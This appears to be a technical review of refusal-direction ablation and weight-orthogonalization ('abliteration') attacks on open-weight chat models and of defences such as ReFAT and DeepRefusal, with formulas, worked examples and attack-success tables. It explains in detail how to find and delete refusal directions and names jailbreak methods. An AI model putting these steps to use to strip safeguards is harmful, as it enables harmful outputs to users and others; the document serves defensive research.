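# Directional ablation and weight orthogonalization attacks on models trained with refusal-feature adversarial training

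## How a refusal direction is found and removed

Directional ablation disables a chat model's refusals by deleting one direction from its internal activations, the numbers the model computes between receiving a prompt and producing an answer. It requires access to the model's weights, but no retraining or examples of harmful answers. Anyone has that access once a developer publishes the weights, as Meta, Google and Alibaba do with Llama, Gemma and Qwen. A permanent version of the attack, written into the weights, is called abliteration. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, note that public sites already host thousands of models altered this way.

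Several research groups have tried to train models that still refuse after the refusal direction is deleted. Refusal-feature adversarial training (ReFAT) fine-tunes a model to refuse while the direction is missing. Representation rerouting (RR), a broader safety method, trains the model to divert its processing of harmful content so that it doesn't produce a usable answer. Whether such a defence appears to work depends a good deal on how the experimenter removes the direction and what they count as a successful attack.

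### Estimating the direction

A transformer, the kind of network behind these models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one long vector of numbers for each token. This running vector is the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector the model looks up in a table. Each layer then adds two updates to it. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP part processes each token on its own:

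x̃ = x + Attn(x)

x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the vector at any depth is the embedding plus the sum of the earlier layers' outputs. The weight edit described below relies on this.

The standard way to find a refusal direction comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran a model on a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, averaged the residual stream over each set, and subtracted:

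d = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

The difference-in-means estimator subtracts the mean activation on harmless prompts from the mean activation on harmful prompts, giving a vector d. Dividing d by its length gives a unit vector r, the refusal direction. The dot product rᵀh measures how far an activation h extends along r, and it is larger on average for harmful prompts than for harmless ones.

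The averages vary with token position and layer. Arditi and colleagues computed a candidate direction in every layer at each of the tokens that the chat format places after the user's instruction, just before the model's reply. They kept the candidate whose removal most reduced refusal, considering only those that made the model refuse harmless requests when added and left its predictions on harmless prompts nearly unchanged when removed. They also excluded candidates from the final layers, because a direction found there might only encode the opening words of refusals, such as "I" in "I cannot". Removing it would block those words without affecting whatever leads the model to refuse.

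The addition test matters because a difference in means alone shows only a correlation. When Arditi and colleagues added d to the activations on harmless requests, the models began to refuse those too. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga can be dangerous. Removing the direction suppresses refusal and adding it produces refusal, which is decent evidence that the model uses it. It is less clear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues use "refusal direction" as a functional label and allow that the vector may stand for something like harm or danger. They also describe their work as an existence proof and say their extraction method is probably not the best available. Later studies have found refusal spread over several directions.

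### Three forms of removal

The simplest form is zeroing. It subtracts from each activation the part that lies along r:

h′ = h − r rᵀh

For example, if the residual stream had only three entries, with refusal direction r = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and activation h = (5, 5, 2), the component of h along r would be 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. Subtracting 7r = (4.2, 5.6, 0) from h leaves h′ = (0.8, −0.6, 2). The dot product of h′ with r is zero, and the third entry is unchanged because r is zero there. Arditi and colleagues applied this subtraction at every layer, after both the attention and the MLP update, and at every token position, using the same r throughout.

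Zeroing assumes that a harmless prompt has a component of about zero along r. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, the paper that introduced ReFAT, found that this fails for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where harmless activations sit well away from zero. They were noticeably closer to zero in a small Gemma model. If harmless prompts sit at some other value, an activation forced to zero looks like nothing the model normally meets, and the model may go on refusing or may produce worse text. Yu and colleagues therefore put the harmless average back after zeroing:

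h′ = h − r rᵀh + (average of r rᵀh over harmless prompts)

If harmless prompts average 2 along r in the three-entry example, the restored vector is (0.8, −0.6, 2) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (2, 1, 2). The harmful prompt's component along r is now 2, the same as the harmless average. Yu and colleagues also estimate a separate r at each layer, whereas Arditi and colleagues use one r for the whole network.

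Yu and colleagues adopted the restoring term after early small-scale experiments in which plain zeroing badly degraded the model. They suggest that the 2024 study may have seen no such damage because harmless activations were near zero, as in the Gemma model. This can be only part of the explanation, because the 2024 study also covered Llama-3 8B, where removal without restoration lowered the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by just 0.8 points. The number of directions may also matter, though neither paper tests this, because deleting a different vector at each layer removes more from the model than deleting one vector everywhere.

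Weight orthogonalization, the technical name for abliteration, leaves the running model alone and changes its stored matrices. Every matrix W that writes to the residual stream becomes

W′ = (I − r rᵀ)W

where I is the identity matrix. The matrices in question are the embedding table (with the table of position embeddings, in models that have one), the attention output matrix in each layer and the MLP output matrix in each layer. Any bias vectors added to those outputs need the same treatment. Zeroing requires someone to intervene in the computation each time the model runs. The edited weights are an ordinary model that anyone can copy and run with standard software.

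### When the weight edit equals zeroing

Arditi and colleagues prove that, for one fixed r, the edit and the running intervention give identical results. The proof follows a single write to the stream. Let x be the stream just before some component writes to it, and let Wt be what the component adds, with t as the component's internal input. Without any intervention the new stream is x + Wt. Zeroing it gives

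(I − r rᵀ)(x + Wt) = (x − r rᵀx) + (I − r rᵀ)Wt

If every earlier write has lost its component along r, then rᵀx = 0 and the first bracket is x. The second term is W′t by definition, so the result is x + W′t, which is what the edited model computes. The condition holds at every layer because the edited embedding table produces vectors with no component along r, and each edited write preserves this.

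For example, suppose x = (4, −3, 1), which is orthogonal to r = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and a model component adds (1, 8, 1) to it. The sum is (5, 5, 2), and removing its projection onto r gives (0.8, −0.6, 2). Editing the matrix instead changes the component's output to (−3.2, 2.4, 1), and adding this to x also gives (0.8, −0.6, 2).

The argument that editing the weights is equivalent to zeroing the stream requires the same direction r at every layer and an edit to every matrix that writes to the stream. It fails for the many tests of defences that use a different direction at each layer. Suppose the first layer's direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0), the second layer's is (1, 0, 0), and the stream after zeroing at the first layer is (0.8, −0.6, 2). The second layer then writes (3, 1, 0). A layer-by-layer test zeroes the whole stream along the second direction, which gives (0, 0.4, 2). Editing the second layer's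 matrices against the second direction changes only the new write, to (0, 1, 0). The stream becomes (0.8, 0.4, 2), which keeps the 0.8 that the first layer contributed along the second direction. Editing the first layer's matrices against both directions would remove that 0.8, but it would also remove the second direction at a depth where the test leaves it in place.

Restoring the harmless average also breaks the equivalence. The output of an edited matrix W′ has no component along r for any input, so W′ cannot supply the constant amount that restoration adds. That would require an extra bias vector, which the formula for W′ does not include.

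The layer-by-layer test with restoration and weight orthogonalization are different attacks, and neither is a special case of the other. The layer-by-layer test removes more directions, each at its own depth. Weight orthogonalization removes one direction from the embedding onward and leaves the component along it at zero, a value that may have been rare during training. Experiments are needed to show how far a defence's results against one attack carry over to the other.

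### What removal does to undefended models

Arditi and colleagues applied their method to 13 open chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3), with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Removing the direction lowered refusal rates and led to unsafe answers in all 13 models. They also tested the weight edit on six of the models, using 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark of harmful requests. The figures are the percentage of requests that the benchmark's own classifier judged the model to have answered. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation.

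| Model | No attack | Edited weights, default system prompt | Edited weights, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

In the Llama-2 rows, the edited 70B model answers 4.4% of the requests when a paragraph of safety instructions precedes them and 62.9% when it is left out. Anyone who holds the weights can leave it out, so the right-hand column is more realistic for this attack. The paragraph's wording does not explain the gap between model families, since Qwen 7B still answered 75.5% when given the Llama-2 system prompt. Across twelve system prompts, the edited Llama-2 7B averaged 30.0% with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, while Qwen 7B averaged 76.7% with a standard deviation of 5.9 points.

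The edit did little harm to general ability. Llama-3 70B went from 79.9 to 79.8 on MMLU and from 91.2 to 90.8 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Llama-3 8B, on which later researchers have tested many of their defences, went from 65.8 to 65.0 on MMLU and from 75.9 to 74.3 on GSM8K. Qwen 7B did worst, losing 6.3 points on GSM8K, and Yi 34B also had losses larger than chance would explain. The exception among the tests was TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods; all 13 models scored lower on it, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. Many of its questions concern conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, so a less cautious model might well answer them differently.

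In 2024, editing a 70B model to remove refusal cost under $5 in computing and seemed to leave nearly everything else intact. Later work has qualified that finding. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested abliteration in six settings on versions of Llama-3.1-8B, some of them defended, and found that capability fell in three and rose in three. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, lose more capability. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, ablated refusal directions in four of them. Harmful compliance rose in all four, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models, and scores on benign reasoning tests typically fell by 5 to 30% of their original value. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) found that newer open models do not uniformly resist removal better than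 their predecessors.

### What the attack success rate measures

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a judge scores as answered after an attack. The judge is normally another language model, fine-tuned to classify responses. An older method searches each response for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. Arditi and colleagues used both a phrase search and a safety classifier, because each misclassifies some responses. When asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, one edited model explained that the Earth is round. The phrase search finds no refusal in this answer and counts the attack as successful, even though the answer is harmless. Another edited model began with a refusal but then answered the harmful request, so the phrase search marked the response as safe.

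With 100 prompts, the standard error is 5 percentage points at an ASR of 50% and 3 points at an ASR of 10%, so a gap of a few points between two defences may be due to sampling error.

The gaps between studies are larger. Yu and colleagues report that ablation brings undefended Llama-3-8B to an ASR of 53.3%, while Muhamed and colleagues report 85.1% for the same model. Both average the verdicts of three classifiers from the same three families. But only Yu and colleagues restore the harmless average, and the two groups test on different sets of requests. Neither paper separates the effects of these differences. A defended model's ASR therefore means little without the undefended figure from the same study.

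A high ASR is fairly easy to interpret because the model gave the harmful answers, but a low ASR is ambiguous. The judge checks only whether a response fulfils the harmful request, and a response can fail to do so for reasons unrelated to robust refusal. For example, a model that only repeated one word would have an ASR of zero. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, point out that a harm classifier scores evasive replies, off-topic replies, gibberish and blanket refusals the same as a well-judged refusal.

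Other measures help tell these cases apart. One is over-refusal, the refusal of benign requests, often ones that merely look risky, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process. The usual test is XSTest, a collection of such prompts. Papers often report the share of prompts the model answers, so higher is better. Undefended Llama-3-8B answers 97.2% of them in Yu and colleagues' test and 94.8% in Muhamed and colleagues' test. If a defended model answers far fewer, its low ASR comes partly from refusing indiscriminately.

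Brugere and colleagues define coherence as the fraction of responses that are well-formed text, without repetition loops, broken-off fragments or gibberish. They also measure directness, the fraction that answer the question. Coherent responses don't always do so. For example, one defended model, asked how to write a controversial blog headline, replied in good English that it was not sure what the user meant by "controversial". Other studies use MT-Bench, in which a judge grades conversational answers out of ten. MMLU alone is a poor guide to response quality, since a model can pick the right option out of four and still be unable to write a usable paragraph.

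When the model broke also matters. A model damaged by the defence's own training will do badly on benign prompts before anyone attacks it. If the model works normally until the attack breaks it, the low ASR shows only that this attack was too crude. A gentler removal, or a better choice of layer, might have suppressed refusal and left the model usable. For this reason, Brugere and colleagues score each defence against the strongest attack that still leaves coherent output, and Muhamed and colleagues track MT-Bench alongside ASR as their attacks escalate. Representation rerouting aims to make processing fail on harmful content, so a defence that produces gibberish in reply to a harmful request may be working as designed. In that case, only replies to benign requests can show whether the model as a whole is broken.

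## Refusal-feature adversarial training: the method and its first tests

Yu and colleagues, who presented ReFAT at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, meant it to defend against jailbreaks as much as ablation. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a harmful answer out of a model that would normally refuse. They argue that a successful jailbreak has nearly the same effect on the activations as deleting the refusal direction, even though someone who can only type prompts can't delete it directly. They also argue that ablation is close to the most damaging change anyone could make to the activations. If both claims hold, a model that learns to refuse without the direction should withstand a wide range of attacks, and its trainers don't need to run any of those attacks during training.

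### What jailbreaks do to the refusal direction

Yu and colleagues ran four attacks on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, using 400 harmful requests from HarmBench. GCG uses gradients to search for a string of tokens that makes a harmful answer more likely when appended to the request. In PAIR, a second language model keeps rewriting the request until the target answers. AutoDAN evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, and HumanJailbreaks is a fixed set of human-written templates.

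For each attack, the researchers kept the requests on which it had succeeded. At each layer, they subtracted the mean activation of the original requests from that of the jailbreak versions to get the average shift that the attack causes. They then measured the cosine similarity between this shift and the reversed refusal direction. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and about 0 for unrelated ones. The shifts from all four attacks aligned much better with the reversed direction than with a control vector, the difference in means between two random halves of the same prompts. This alignment appeared in all but the earliest layers.

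To test for cause and effect, they ran the successful jailbreaks again and set the component along the refusal direction back to its usual level for harmful requests:

h′ = h − r rᵀh + (average of r rᵀh over the original harmful requests)

If harmful requests average 7 along r and a jailbreak lowers the component to 3, restoration returns it to 7. The success rates of all four attacks fell sharply.

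The jailbreaks therefore worked only while the component was low, but this doesn't show that they worked by lowering it. A jailbreak might disguise a request so well that the model misclassifies it as harmless, and the low component would then be a result of that error. Restoration would still bring the refusal back, because adding the direction makes models refuse even innocent questions, as with the request about yoga. A natural control is to restore the component on benign prompts and see whether the model still answers them. Yu and colleagues report benchmark scores that may serve this purpose, and they hardly change (for Llama-3-8B, MMLU goes from 65.9 to 65.5 and MT-Bench from 7.24 to 7.07). However, they attribute these scores to restoration in the text but label them as ablation in the table. If the text is right, the scores are good evidence that restoration doesn't cause blanket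 refusal, though they are then hard to reconcile with the yoga example.

Other researchers have found that jailbreaks work in more varied ways. *JailbreakLens* (2024) reports that in Llama-2-7B, GCG did not reduce the refusal signal but raised a separate signal for agreeing to a request from −0.02 to 0.98. *HARC* (2026) separates a harmfulness direction from a refusal direction and reports three patterns while the model reads the prompt. DAN, a template that asks the model to play a character without rules, lowers the refusal signal and leaves the harmfulness signal intact. PAIR makes the request look harmless, although the refusal signal rises. CodeAttack, which hides the request in a programming task, suppresses both signals.

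These findings may be compatible with the alignment that Yu and colleagues measured. Their harmful prompts differ from their harmless ones both in harmfulness and in whether the model refuses, so the difference in means probably mixes the two, and an attack that lowers either one would shift activations against that difference. But Yu and colleagues' phrase "universal mechanism" is too strong, because jailbreaks tend to push activations in a similar overall direction but seem to do so in different ways.

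### How close ablation comes to the worst case

In adversarial training, the trainer looks for the perturbation that does the most damage to each example and then trains the model to behave well in spite of it. For perturbations of the activations, the objective is

maximise over the weights: average over requests of [ min over δ of z(H + δ) ]

where H stands for the model's activations on a harmful request, δ is an added perturbation of limited size, and z is a safety score that compares the likelihood of a refusal with that of a compliant answer. Finding the worst δ usually takes many gradient steps for every batch. Yu and colleagues want to use the refusal direction in its place, which is far cheaper, so they need to show that it does comparable damage.

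Their test used HarmBench requests that each model refuses. For each request, they ran the model 100 times, each time adding a unit vector to the residual stream at all layers. Of these vectors, 99 were random and one pointed along the refusal direction. They ranked the 100 vectors by their effect on z. The refusal directions they estimated in the last few layers ranked close to the worst case.

Random vectors are a very weak baseline here because the residual stream of Llama-3-8B has 4,096 dimensions. The cosine similarity between a random vector and any fixed direction is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016, and the largest of 99 such values is usually about 0.04. Let g be the direction in which a small push reduces safety fastest. For small perturbations, a vector's effect is proportional to its cosine similarity with g. A vector with a similarity of 0.1 would therefore almost certainly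 rank above all 99 random ones, yet do only a tenth of the damage of g itself. The ranking shows that the refusal direction matters much more than a random one, but establishing that it is near the worst case would require a comparison with a perturbation found by optimisation.

The printed formulas also have the wrong signs for their purpose. They define z as the log-likelihood of the refusal divided by that of the compliant answer. Both values are negative, so if an attack swaps a refusal value of −2 with a compliant value of −40, z rises from 0.05 to 20, although Yu and colleagues treat a lower score as less safe. Their ranking formula adds the refusal direction to the activations, which encourages refusal, whereas an attack would subtract it. These may be slips in the write-up, since the surrounding text makes the intention clear.

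*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) provides better evidence. In it, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues used gradient descent to find refusal directions in undefended Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 models, and compared them with the difference in means. Both kinds of direction worked about equally well for ablation, but the optimised ones did better on average when they subtracted a fixed multiple of each direction at a single layer. Their search also rewarded directions that leave harmless answers unchanged, so it didn't look only for the worst case. Even so, the results suggest that the difference in means is a good choice for ablating an undefended model but a weaker one for added perturbations, which the objective above describes. They also found multi-dimensional cones in which every direction affects refusal, so removing one direction per layer may leave others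 that a model can use.

### The training loop

Yu and colleagues trained on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests paired with helpful answers. They added 150 XSTest prompts to discourage over-refusal. The loss for harmful requests is

L_refuse = −p · E[log P(y | x, direction removed)] − (1 − p) · E[log P(y | x)]

where x is the request, y is the refusal and E is the average over the training data. The model thus learns to give the same refusal with and without the direction, and p sets how often the direction is missing. For harmless requests, there is an ordinary loss on the helpful answer, with the activations left alone:

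L_utility = −E[log P(y | x)]

The total loss is the sum of the two. Without L_utility, the model could satisfy L_refuse by refusing everything.

Training changes the activations, so a direction computed at the start would soon be out of date. Every four steps, the algorithm samples 32 harmful and 32 harmless training requests, runs them through the current model and computes a new difference in means for each layer. On each batch, with probability p, it removes these directions from the activations on harmful requests. The gradient step then updates the weights to make the refusals and the helpful answers more likely. In normal use, the finished model runs without this removal.

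Yu and colleagues tried p values of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and chose 0.5 because it best balanced safety on ordinary harmful requests with safety on jailbreaks. They removed the directions from roughly the last three quarters of the layers (layers 8 to 32 in Llama-3-8B). They updated the model through LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. One pass through the data was enough, and longer training led to overfitting and a higher average attack success rate.

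### What the loss asks of the model

Consider a single layer, and write the difference in means as d = μ_H − μ_S, where μ_H is the harmful average and μ_S the harmless one. The loss removes d from every harmful activation. The new harmful mean is

μ_H − d = μ_H − (μ_H − μ_S) = μ_S

and the two class averages coincide. For example, if three harmful requests have components of 5, 7 and 9 along the refusal direction and three harmless ones have 1, 2 and 3, the averages are 7 and 2. Subtracting the gap of 5 moves the harmful requests to 0, 2 and 4, which also average 2. The averages agree in every other direction as well, because the whole difference between them lay along d.

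*LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts from activations, proves that when classes have equal average activations, no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess, under any of the usual convex losses. A model that refused whenever a weighted sum of its activations at this layer passed a threshold could no longer do so reliably. To keep its loss low, it has to base refusal on something else.

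The model can still distinguish harmful from harmless requests when their average activations are equal. Suppose that half the harmful requests have a component of +3 along some other direction, the other half have −3, and harmless requests have 0. Both classes average zero and a linear classifier fails, but the component's absolute value separates them perfectly. A transformer's MLP layers can compute such nonlinear functions. The model can also use information from the early layers, where nothing is removed. Yu and colleagues define the activations in their loss as those at the last token of the user's turn, so attention could still bring in evidence from earlier tokens.

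Ablation can also change how a ReFAT model's answer begins without disabling whatever produces the refusal. In the sample responses that Yu and colleagues print, ablation makes both the original Llama-3-8B and the ReFAT version open in a friendly, playful tone. The original then helps with the request, while the ReFAT version declines in the next sentence and sometimes explains why the request is harmful.

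The averages coincide exactly only in the idealised case. In practice, each estimate uses 64 prompts and can be a few steps old. Subtractions at many layers also add up, because the residual stream carries each change forward. If the gap is 5 at two consecutive layers, the first subtraction lowers the harmful average from 7 to 2, and the second lowers it to −3.

Yu and colleagues may not have trained with this subtraction. Their loss and pseudocode subtract d, but in the text they describe the training step as their test-time ablation without the term that restores the harmless average. That would be plain zeroing, which doesn't accumulate but would put harmful requests at 0 along the refusal direction while harmless ones stayed at 2. The model could then learn the shortcut of refusing whenever the component is missing. This shortcut would fail against the attack Yu and colleagues used for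 testing, which sets the component to the harmless average. The trained models mostly kept refusing under that attack, so the shortcut can't be the main thing they learned.

Under either reading, the loss trains the model to refuse harmful prompts without its refusal direction, but doesn't train it to give up that direction. Merchan, Mody and Vogelstein (2026), in *Does Representation Matching Make Refusal Harder to Ablate?*, adapted ReFAT to Llama-3.2-1B and trained linear classifiers to recognise harmful prompts from its activations. The best classifier was 99.3% accurate on the ReFAT model and 99.2% on the original. The classifiers used activations with nothing removed, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. An attacker who estimates a difference in means on a ReFAT model will still find a clear difference, and the defence depends on how much refusal remains after the attacker removes that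 direction.

### Results on three models

Yu and colleagues tested each model on 400 harmful requests, 200 each from HarmBench and AdvBench. Their control, refusal training, uses the same data and losses with p set to zero. The figures are attack success rates in percent.

| Model | No attack | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Human-Jailbreaks | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 10.4 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 2.1 | 7.1 | 53.3 |
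| with refusal training | 4.9 | 28.3 | 29.1 | 1.5 | 7.2 | 50.8 |
| with ReFAT | 7.6 | 13.3 | 11.5 | 0.9 | 5.5 | 10.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 41.1 | 63.5 | 69.7 | 77.4 | 72.9 | 85.6 |
| with refusal training | 13.5 | 57.5 | 43.4 | 50.1 | 15.3 | 70.0 |
| with ReFAT | 5.8 | 16.6 | 21.8 | 28.5 | 6.5 | 21.1 |
| Gemma-7B | 28.7 | 61.4 | 38.4 | 13.0 | 26.2 | 92.8 |
| with refusal training | 5.1 | 54.7 | 29.5 | 11.8 | 9.9 | 44.2 |
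| with ReFAT | 5.2 | 11.6 | 8.8 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 18.8 |

On Llama-3-8B, ReFAT lowers the success rate of ablation from 53.3% to 10.4%, which is 2.8 points above its rate with no attack. Refusal training alone barely helps on this model, so nearly all of the gain comes from removing the direction during training. On Gemma-7B, refusal training alone lowers the success rate of ablation from 92.8% to 44.2%, about two thirds of the total improvement, and ReFAT lowers it to 18.8%. With 400 requests, the standard error is at most 2.5 points, so these reductions are much too large to be sampling noise. Yu and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between training runs.

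Yu and colleagues also compared ReFAT with defences that search for damaging inputs or perturbations during training. R2D2 trains on a changing pool of GCG prompts, and continuous adversarial training (CAT) perturbs the token embeddings along gradients. On Llama-3-8B, ablation succeeded 43.9% of the time against R2D2, 36.5% against CAT and 45.0% against latent adversarial training. ReFAT's lead is smaller and less consistent against jailbreak prompts. CAT did slightly better than ReFAT against GCG on Llama-3-8B, with an attack success rate of 11.8%, and R2D2 did slightly better against AutoDAN on Mistral-7B, with 27.4%. ReFAT's clearest advantage is against ablation, the attack closest to what it trained on. ReFAT also had some advantage in tuning, because Yu and colleagues searched for its settings but ran R2D2 and CAT with their published defaults. They say, however, that small changes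 to those defaults often made results much worse.

ReFAT takes little compute. Each step of ordinary fine-tuning takes one forward and one backward pass through the model, while ReFAT takes 1.5 forward passes and one backward. CAT takes 11 of each, and R2D2 takes 2,566 forward and 6 backward. Yu and colleagues report that ReFAT uses about 1,700 times fewer total passes than R2D2, but this figure matches the ratio of forward passes alone. The ratio for forward and backward passes combined is about 1,000.

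ReFAT hardly reduced general ability. On Llama-3-8B, MMLU fell from 65.9 to 65.2 and MT-Bench from 7.24 to 6.98, and both scores were a little higher than after refusal training. Llama answered 97.6% of XSTest prompts, up from 97.2%, while Mistral-7B dropped from 92.4% to 88.4%, the same as with refusal training. These XSTest figures are probably too favorable to the method, because training included 150 XSTest prompts and the test used 100 others. Yu and colleagues also counted refusals on 5,700 MMLU questions. The ReFAT versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma refused 0, 2 and 6 of them. This rules out indiscriminate refusal, but few exam questions look risky enough to make a cautious model refuse.

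Merchan and colleagues saw much more over-refusal. Their ReFAT version of Llama-3.2-1B refused 23.8% of harmless prompts after one pass through the data and 21.2% after three, while the original refused 7.8%. Their model was much smaller, they updated all its weights while Yu and colleagues used LoRA, and they trained without XSTest prompts. Any of these could explain the difference. ReFAT's low over-refusal seems to depend on details of the training recipe largely unrelated to the refusal direction.

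GCG still succeeded 13.3% of the time on the ReFAT version of Llama-3-8B, and Yu and colleagues examined some of the successful attacks. The prompts often made the model answer in a language other than English or in very casual, slangy English. The harmless prompts used to compute the refusal directions were mostly in standard written English. A direction estimated from them may miss part of what marks a request as harmful in another language or register, and in that case the training gives the model little practice at refusing such requests. Yu and colleagues suggest computing the directions from more varied prompts, but they did not test this.

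### Which ablation they tested

The ablation in the table is the layer-by-layer test with restoration, which isn't equivalent to weight orthogonalization. Yu and colleagues never edited the weights of a ReFAT model. Their attack also removes one direction per layer, once, but an attacker could then estimate a new direction after removing the earlier ones. Muhamed and colleagues point out that earlier work on these defences did not include such repeated attacks or automated edits to the weights. They tried both on Llama-3-8B, and Brugere and colleagues tested ReFAT against weight edits on eight base models.

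Two further details leave the 10.4% figure open to interpretation. Yu and colleagues don't specify whether they estimated the test directions on the original model or the defended one, and directions from the original may fit the defended model badly. They also measured MT-Bench and MMLU on ReFAT models only without ablation. The sample answers under ablation are coherent refusals, but there are too few to show that the other low-scoring answers were refusals too.

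On their smaller model, Merchan and colleagues ran an optimised attack, which the comparison with random vectors had lacked. They used gradient descent to find a set of directions whose removal at every layer made refusal less likely on harmful prompts without much changing the model's predictions on harmless ones. They measured how often the model still refused, so here a higher figure for harmful prompts means a stronger defence.

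| Directions removed | Original: refuses harmful | ReFAT: refuses harmful | ReFAT: refuses harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.2 | 100.0 | 23.8 |
| 1 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 18.2 |
| 4 | 31.2 | 53.0 | 21.8 |
| 8 | 16.0 | 40.8 | 20.6 |
| 16 | 26.8 | 75.8 | 26.4 |

Removing a single well-chosen direction cuts the ReFAT model's refusals from 100% to 60%, not far above the original model's 53%. ReFAT's advantage is larger when more directions are removed. Some of this advantage means less than it appears to, because the ReFAT model also refuses about a fifth of harmless prompts throughout. The 75.8% refusal rate with 16 directions removed most likely reflects a poor search, since the attacker could have removed the 8 directions that worked better plus 8 unimportant ones.

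Merchan and colleagues repeatedly ablated difference-in-means directions until refusals fell clearly below 30%. This took 4 directions in the original model, 5 after ordinary fine-tuning on refusals and helpful answers, 9 after one pass of ReFAT, and 12 after three. In a shorter training run of eight steps, however, the ordinarily fine-tuned model still refused 98.0% of harmful prompts after one direction was removed, compared with 87.8% for the ReFAT model. They trained each model only once and estimated a separate direction for each, so a poor estimate for the ordinarily fine-tuned model could explain that reversal. They also note that removing even twenty directions takes very little effort for someone who holds the weights.

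## Fixed and recomputed directions in training: the DeepRefusal experiments

ReFAT recomputes its directions every four steps because training keeps changing the activations. DeepRefusal, the method Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, instead computes one refusal direction before training and removes that same direction throughout. They also trained a version with recomputed directions, and ablation worked almost as well on it as on a model that had never trained with ablation. There are good reasons to doubt that this result carries over to ReFAT, but if it does, ReFAT gives little protection against ablation.

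### How DeepRefusal trains a model

Xie and colleagues choose the direction much as Arditi and colleagues did. They keep the candidate that best meets two requirements. Removing it must make the model comply with harmful requests, and adding it must make the model refuse harmless ones. They then use this single direction, r, for the whole network.

During fine-tuning, two coin flips decide whether to remove r from an activation. One flip is for the layer and the other is for the token position within that layer:

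h′ = h − Q · M · r rᵀh

Q and M are each 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so the removal happens with probability p². At p = 0.5, the value Xie and colleagues chose, it affects a quarter of the activations. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, so a token's residual stream loses its component along r about eight times per forward pass. Each removal erases what earlier layers wrote along r, though later layers can write it again. The pseudocode also applies the removal to the attention and MLP outputs.

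For each batch, ReFAT randomly chooses whether to remove its directions from all the chosen layers or from none. DeepRefusal makes this choice separately for each of 32 layers, so at p = 0.5 the chance of removal at every layer is about one in four billion. A DeepRefusal model therefore practically never trains with the direction removed at every layer, as it is in an attack.

The other part of the training deals with prefilling, an attack in which someone writes the opening of the model's reply and lets the model continue. Many chat models refuse in their first few words or not at all, so a compliant opening often gets past them. DeepRefusal puts the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer into the reply and trains the model to refuse from there. The loss is

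L = α · E[−log P(refusal | harmful request, harmful opening)] + (1 − α) · E[−log P(y | x)]

with r removed at random in both terms and α = 0.2. Here x is a request without a planted opening and y is the right response to it. The printed formula defines x as harmless, but the text and pseudocode also include harmful requests paired with refusals.

The removal also applies to harmless requests, whereas ReFAT removes directions only on harmful ones. This prevents the model from learning to refuse whenever the component along r is missing, because the component is missing just as often on requests the model should answer.

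The training set had 2,000 harmful requests, 4,000 ordinary conversations and 500 benign prompts that look risky. One pass took about 45 minutes on a single A100 GPU.

### Results under ablation

Xie and colleagues tested on 500 harmful requests drawn from three benchmarks. They ran two versions of ablation, one using the direction from the original chat model and the other using a direction recomputed on the model under attack. The control below was trained on the same data and harmful openings, but without removing any direction during training. The figures are attack success rates in percent.

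| Model | Training | Original model's direction | Model's own direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | none | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| | control | 76.6 | 77.7 |
| | DeepRefusal | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Gemma-7B | none | 78.9 | 78.9 |
| | control | 76.6 | 77.4 |
| | DeepRefusal | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | none | 90.4 | 90.4 |
| | control | 16.3 | 80.6 |
| | DeepRefusal | 0.0 | 36.9 |

Ablation almost stops working on Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B, and the control rows show that nearly all of the gain comes from removing r during training. Llama-2-7B still answers more than a third of the requests. Xie and colleagues don't explain this exception, and say only that, in general, a model's size, architecture and training data can affect the defence.

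The attack was strong, judging by its 92.5% success rate on undefended Llama-3-8B, compared with 53.3% on the same model in Yu and colleagues' test of ReFAT. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, since Xie and colleagues don't name the judge they used. They also don't measure response quality under ablation, so it is unclear how many failed attacks ended in a proper refusal.

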